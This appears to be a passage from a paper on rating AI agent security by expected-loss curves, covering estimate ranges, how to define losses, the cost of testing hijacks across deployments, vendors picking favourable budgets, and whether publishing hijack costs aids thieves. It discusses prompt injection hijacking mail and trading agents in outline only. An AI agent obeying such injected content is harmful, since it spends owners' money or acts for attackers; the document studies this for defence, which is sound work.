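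A low incident count is hard to interpret because owners may not notice an attack or may not disclose it. Total losses are a poor guide in the early years, since one large theft can make up most of the total. An incident is hard to place on the curve unless the report includes the number of attempts, the attacker's costs and the amount recovered.

A rating trial takes weeks, an outside attack takes perhaps a month, and collecting enough incidents may take years. Designers could release a metric after the first two checks, as long as they label it as untested against real losses.

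### Are loss estimates falsely precise?

The strongest argument against loss curves is that a figure such as $634 looks more exact than it is. Braband criticises the IEC draft for "pseudo-quantification", and the same criticism would apply to a loss curve built on guesses.

Reporting a range shows readers how uncertain an estimate is. If flaw B's success rate per attempt is somewhere between 0.5% and 2%, the expected loss within 100 attempts is between $394 and $867. Flaw A's owners might recover only half of their losses instead of 90%, which would raise A's expected loss to $100. B is still clearly worse at 100 attempts, so the team can act without better estimates. If the ranges had overlapped, the team could not have told from its data which flaw was worse. A band label such as High depends on similar guesses, but readers can't see them or test how much they matter.

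Deciding what counts as a loss may be a bigger problem than measuring it. The problem arises even for the trading agents in *Fake News, Real Crashes*, where all the harm is financial. One false piece of good news made an agent place about $16,000 of trades, but the paper puts the economic effect of a single item at only about $30. A curve based on the first figure would be more than 500 times as high as one based on the second, so the report has to define the loss as well as estimate it.

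### Testing costs, chosen budgets and help for attackers

Measuring a curve costs more than filling in a form, but often less than it seems. Suppose a tester makes ten attempts on each of 30 deployments, at $1 per attempt. With flaw A, the tester can expect to hijack about six deployments, succeeding on every attempt against them, while with flaw B the tester can expect about three successes in total, mostly on different deployments. These 300 attempts cost $300 and are usually enough to tell the two patterns apart. Finding a good attack costs more, but the vendor can do that once and share the results with all its customers. Full testing makes most sense where the agent can do serious harm and the result could change what the team does.

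Vendors may also choose budgets that make their products look safer. The vendor of a product with flaw B could test a single attempt and truthfully advertise an expected loss of $10. Publishing the whole curve prevents this, but only up to the largest budget tested. If customers need a single figure, someone other than the vendor should set the budget before the test begins.

The same applies to the other rules. Naik and colleagues report that they adopted a rule about missing evidence after seeing their first results, and that it changed the levels of 11 of their 30 agents. A vendor allowed to choose a rule after seeing the results could pick whichever one gave its own product the best result.

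Publishing how much it costs to hijack each product could help attackers choose targets. If one mail assistant costs $200 to hijack and a rival costs $20,000, a thief will prefer the first. But thieves can learn much of this by trying both products, whereas most customers will never run such a test. Publication also gives the weaker vendor a reason to improve. The report can leave out the text of working attacks, which is far more useful to a thief than the cost figures.

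The objection is strongest when a flaw is easy to exploit and the vendor has no fix, as will often be true of prompt injection. The vendor could then tell its customers before publishing the figure and give them time to withdraw risky permissions, such as permission to pay invoices without approval.
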